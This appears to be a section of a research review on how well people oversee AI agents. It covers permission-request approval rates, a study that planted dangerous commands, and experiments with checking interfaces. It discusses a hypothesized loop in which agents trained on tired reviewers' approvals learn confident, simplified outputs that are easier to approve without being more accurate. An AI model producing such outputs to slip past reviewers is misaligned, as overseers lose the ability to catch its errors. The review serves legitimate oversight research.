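| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Two users could each approve 97 percent of an agent's requests, even if one catches every dangerous command and the other catches none. So a rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent had become better at choosing commands.

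The records also leave out people who have stopped answering permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and many users have created rules that automatically allow broad classes of commands.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. This may reflect closer attention, but users may also reject a good plan because they changed their minds. The rejection rate does not measure how many flawed plans users approve. In the shared-planning experiment by He and colleagues, people who could not edit the plans trusted 87 percent of the flawed ones.

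Measuring detection requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

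This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97 percent figure. However, the testers were working in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects, and they might have been more careful with their own files. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more requests, so the later figure may include more of the least careful testers.

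Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. A system that blocked everything would score 100 percent, so a full comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that people and the check would each block.

Permission requests also differ from verifying output after the work is done. Each request covers a single action the agent has not yet taken, and a person can approve every action correctly and still receive a wrong result. The testers' results show that people may pay little attention to a routine request, but they include no ratings of how sure people felt.

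### Whether overseeing agents wears down the ability to oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that inattention is only part of the problem, because the way companies design agents also gradually damages the abilities people need to oversee them. This is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

One argument is that agents create a lot of work for users, who have to approve actions, follow a long record and foresee consequences while pursuing their own goals. People cope by approving quickly and relying on rules of thumb. As they do less of the task themselves, they lose practice at it and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are least able to step in when something unusual goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

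Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans. Users would then find the agents' work easier to approve even if it were no more accurate.

The cited evidence is strongest for the short-term part of the argument. Research on automation bias and the interviews with developers support the claim that people miss errors and take shortcuts. The drop in refusals during the testers' sessions also fits this claim.

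The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is less direct. The paper cites an observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI, a different skill from overseeing agents. It also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone would catch. For evidence about agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on interviews and personal accounts. Passi also co-wrote the study of developers, which was based on one interview per person and so can't show that anyone's ability declined.

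Their feedback loop is also a hypothesis. The research they cite supports individual parts of it, such as people's preference for models that agree with them, but does not show that tired reviewers have changed how an agent behaves.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the objection some support, because participants fixed more hidden defects after receiving feedback. However, the experiment was too short to reveal a slow loss of skill.

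Mitchell and colleagues accept that better displays and explanations would help, but not that they would solve the problem. They argue that explanations can also increase misplaced trust, and that no display can make up for exhaustion or a lack of expertise.

Testing the claim of lasting damage would take months. Researchers could randomly assign professionals to do the same kind of task with or without an agent, and measure how many errors they catch in comparable outputs at the start and end. If the agent users got worse relative to the others, that would support the claim.

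### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly and override them. Under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A reviewer's stated confidence would be poor evidence of effective oversight, because people can be sure of a verdict without having caught the error. In the controlled web-agent experiment, people who used the new interface were at least as confident in their wrong verdicts as in their right ones. The analysts in Anthropic's trial were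 about equally confident whether or not they had followed the agent closely. A company could get better evidence by planting known errors in an agent's work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and counting how many its reviewers find.

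## Experiments on interfaces meant to improve checking

Planting known errors in an AI system's work also lets researchers test which displays help people find them. Some displays make people think before they accept an answer. Others show a confidence estimate for the AI's answer, add a second model's assessment or present the reasoning differently. Several of these displays led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but some also led them to reject more right ones. Few of the experiments measured how confident people were in their verdicts.

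### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist or an enforced wait, interrupts a quick decision so that people have to think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient that needed replacing.

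In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing versions made people choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the published averages.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
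| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | none shown | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

People using the forcing versions followed fewer wrong suggestions and chose correctly more often on meals where the AI was wrong. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, because people using the forcing versions also seem to have made slightly worse choices when the AI was right.

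That loss of about 5 points could be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters more as the AI gets better. The forcing versions raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right, so they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 percent of the time (5 ÷ 24). With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, people would catch more errors but be about 4 points less accurate overall.

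The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

People rated the forcing versions as more complex, but across all participants they were not significantly less willing to use them. Willingness fell mainly among the half of participants who most enjoy demanding thinking, from 3.75 to 3.44 out of 5, and their trust in the system fell from 3.89 to 3.56. This group also benefited most clearly, following 57 percent of wrong suggestions instead of 77 percent. The other half's rate fell from 50 to 37 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

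The Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such obstacles but consumers to abandon systems that impose them. If he is right, a design that improves checking in an experiment won't help consumers who stop using it.

### Questions about an AI's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced reflection with longer tasks. They asked 214 people to review a language model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

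Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who imagined a different step accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance. None of the three groups differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment gives little support to the abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance".

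The published results are hard to interpret because a further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw figures. In the adjusted analysis, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work accurately, although their raw accuracy was the highest of the four groups. People also judged flawed work more accurately than sound work in this analysis, while the raw figures show the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had mistakenly calculated the odds of inaccurate judgments instead of accurate ones. In that case, looking for assumptions did help.

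Participants thought the question about a different step was more helpful, even though the people who answered it did worst. Mental workload was about the same in all four groups.

The requirements-and-assumptions interface in the controlled web-agent experiment listed the agent's assumptions, whereas here people had to work them out. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly, but *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* offers some support for leaving work to the reader. In two studies, 264 and 210 people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Leaving out part of the AI's explanation reduced overreliance on its incorrect suggestions.

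### Stating how confident the AI is

A confidence score could help people decide which answers to check if it is lower when the AI is wrong. Fregosi and colleagues tested this in their logic puzzle experiment, in which 184 people answered 20 puzzles before and after seeing a simulated AI system's suggestions. Each suggestion came with high, medium or low confidence, and half the suggestions were right.

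In eight puzzles, the confidence was what the researchers called calibrated, meaning high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one. In seven others it was miscalibrated, meaning high for a wrong suggestion or low for a right one. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from first to final answer when confidence was calibrated (95 percent interval 18 to 23), but by only 2 points when it was miscalibrated (0 to 4).

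Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual sense, classifying the stated confidence on each puzzle separately instead of comparing average confidence with average accuracy. When a suggestion was wrong, "calibrated" therefore meant low confidence and "miscalibrated" meant high confidence. People switched from right answers to wrong suggestions far more often when the stated confidence was high.

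The experiment shows that stated confidence guides people, and that this helps when the confidence matches how likely the suggestion is to be right. It does not show that adding scores improves accuracy, because every suggestion came with a score. Part of the 20-point gain must come from the suggestions themselves. Everyone also worked on the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. Misleading scores could do more harm on tasks where people are more often right on their own. In a pilot study, people solved only about 26 percent of the puzzles alone, so most had no right answer to give up.

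A confidence score helps people check an agent's output only if it tends to be lower when the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent is right on 70 of 100 outputs, and someone rechecks only those with low scores.

| Invented scores | Outputs rechecked | Errors among them, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% confidence for every output | None or all | 0 or 30 |
| Low for 20 of the wrong outputs and 10 of the right ones | 30 | 20 |
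| Low for 4 of the wrong outputs and 10 of the right ones | 14 | 4 |

The score in the first row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the person choose what to recheck. Using the score in the second row, the person would recheck two thirds of the errors. In the third row, the agent's scores are nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so anyone who relies on them will miss most of the errors.

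Real confidence scores from language models are somewhat informative. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how well two models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. Rescaling the scores to match average accuracy more closely did not necessarily improve this separation.

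A web agent's confidence score is more likely to reflect an error when the agent has some sign that something is wrong. For example, the agent could report that it was unsure if it had to estimate the price of a child's ticket, but it may have no reason to lower its score if it never came across two of Apple's directors.

### Cues that prompt people to check

In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue that expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure…" motivate people to check an agent's answer. They studied checking behavior in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and found positive effects on user experience.

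People who checked answers using the agent's explanation reported less trust and reliance than people who went to the sources, but found the process smoother. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which a machine explanation increased trust in the AI. The results may differ because an explanation from a system that has just expressed doubt gives people a chance to find fault with it, while a source often confirms the answer.

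If people chose their own method, the difference may also arise because those who already trusted the agent preferred to check the sources. Relying less on the agent is an improvement only when the agent is wrong. The reported differences are in trust, reliance and ease, so they don't show which method makes checking more accurate.

### Critiques and suggestions from another model

A second model could point out problems that the first one missed. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early success in which people who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50 percent more flaws than people who didn't. But people who find more flaws don't necessarily judge a summary more accurately, since a critique can also lead them to think a sound summary is faulty.

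More recent models can find many errors by themselves. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People also have trouble spotting omissions in an agent's work, so a second model may be least helpful with the kind of error people need help finding.

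Litvak did not count false alarms. Combining several systems' reports also combines their false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one. The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would accept the correct criticisms and dismiss the false ones.

Shi and colleagues tested how AI help affects human judgment, using 416 people and 3,957 questions about safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was being deceptive. In one form, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered those where its confidence was high. The figures below are based on the most common answer among three people.

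| | Three answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Right when the model alone was wrong, without and with help | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change when the model alone was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy changed little, but people corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 percent with Gemini's. These comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

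Offering people several answers did little to make them question the one the model favoured, even though they could not see which one it was. On questions about deception, when the model favoured a wrong answer but the right one was also listed, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time. The same model wrote the arguments for all the answers. Gemini's smaller questions also left people little to work out; in a set of questions about culture, the model had already filled in 96 percent of the answers.

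In the first study of *Confirmation bias* (2025), showing people arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) asks people to judge a critique of a critique. On one set of mathematics questions, people's accuracy was 53.1 percent at the first stage of criticism and 56.3 percent at the second. With a larger model, their mean confidence on the mathematics questions rose from 2.19 when they answered for themselves to 3.63 by the later stages. The accuracy and confidence figures come from different models, so it is unclear from them whether the extra confidence was justified.

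### Interactive views of a solution

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest improvements in error detection. In its experiment, 125 students had to judge ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems and name the faulty step in any they thought was wrong. Nine of the solutions contained an error.

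One group read the solution as ordinary text. The other groups saw the same reasoning as highlighted text, simple code or a diagram linking each quantity to the next. All three interactive views included a summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity and buttons for moving through the steps.

| | Text | Interactive text | Interactive code | Interactive diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
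| Right verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step correctly identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Mean time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

Each interactive view led to significantly more correct verdicts than the text did. The time savings were not significant in pairwise comparisons. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of the three, but they also compared the views in separate tests.

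The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms because each student saw only one correct solution, which gave about 30 verdicts on correct solutions per view. A student who rejected every solution would have been right 90 percent of the time, more often than any of the groups.

We can still work out limits for error detection. Correct solutions contribute between 0 and 10 percentage points to a group's share of right verdicts, depending on how many of them the group judged correctly. Students with the diagram therefore caught between 84 and 95 percent of the errors, and students with ordinary text caught between 71 and 82 percent. These ranges do not overlap, so in this sample the diagram group caught more errors regardless of how either group judged the correct solutions. The ranges for interactive text and code do overlap with the range for ordinary text.

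The result contrasts with the experiment by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, in which students with highlighted solutions missed more errors. Differences between the experiments could have affected the results. Zhou and colleagues showed most of their solutions step by step and made students locate each error, and the students soon had reason to expect an error. In Nguyen's experiment, half of the solutions in the pool were wrong.

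### New evidence and independent judgment

AI help with checking seems to work better when it gives people evidence to judge for themselves instead of the AI's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI fact-checking assistant improved people's accuracy, but showing its verdicts, explanations and confidence led people to rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

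This fits the Bayesian argument that repeating an agent's claims should not change anyone's mind much. People can also supply the missing evidence themselves. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed earlier experiments that had reported better oversight and concluded that part of the improvement probably came from people knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

However, an interface can improve checking without adding new evidence, and adding evidence does not always improve checking. The interactive diagrams contained no reasoning that the text lacked, and the highlighted paths in the maze experiments contained no more than the paths described in words. Both helped because people already had everything they needed to find the error. A clearer view of an agent's trace can likewise help people notice a miscalculated saving, but not a film the agent never found.

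In the second study of *Confirmation bias*, people researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Someone who already has an answer in mind may search for pages that support it. Giving people a browser or live evidence pages could therefore make them more confident without helping them catch errors.

The evidence is also mixed on whether it helps people to form a judgment first, which should give them something to compare with the AI's answer. Everyone in the logic puzzle experiment answered alone first, but many still gave up a right answer when wrong advice came with high confidence. Analysts in Anthropic's trial also often switched to the agent's answer when it differed from their own.

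A first judgment can also make people ignore good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos without help and then reviewed ratings from a panel of three AI agents, some containing planted errors. They changed their ratings in 21 percent of cases when the AI was wrong and 17 percent when it was right. Keeping their own ratings protected them from many of the AI's errors, but they did so about as often when the AI was right.

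The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. At those rates, if a more reliable system got 50 of 1,000 ratings wrong, the experts would flag 22 of the errors and 95 correct ratings, so about four in five flags would be mistaken.

The confidence people gain from help can also distort how their verdicts are used. Shi and colleagues tested a rule that chose between a person's answer and the model's by comparing their adjusted confidence scores. People who had worked through Gemini's smaller questions were more confident than unaided people, so the rule chose their answers more often. The rule's choices were 0.5 percentage points less accurate than with unaided people, although the interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.6.
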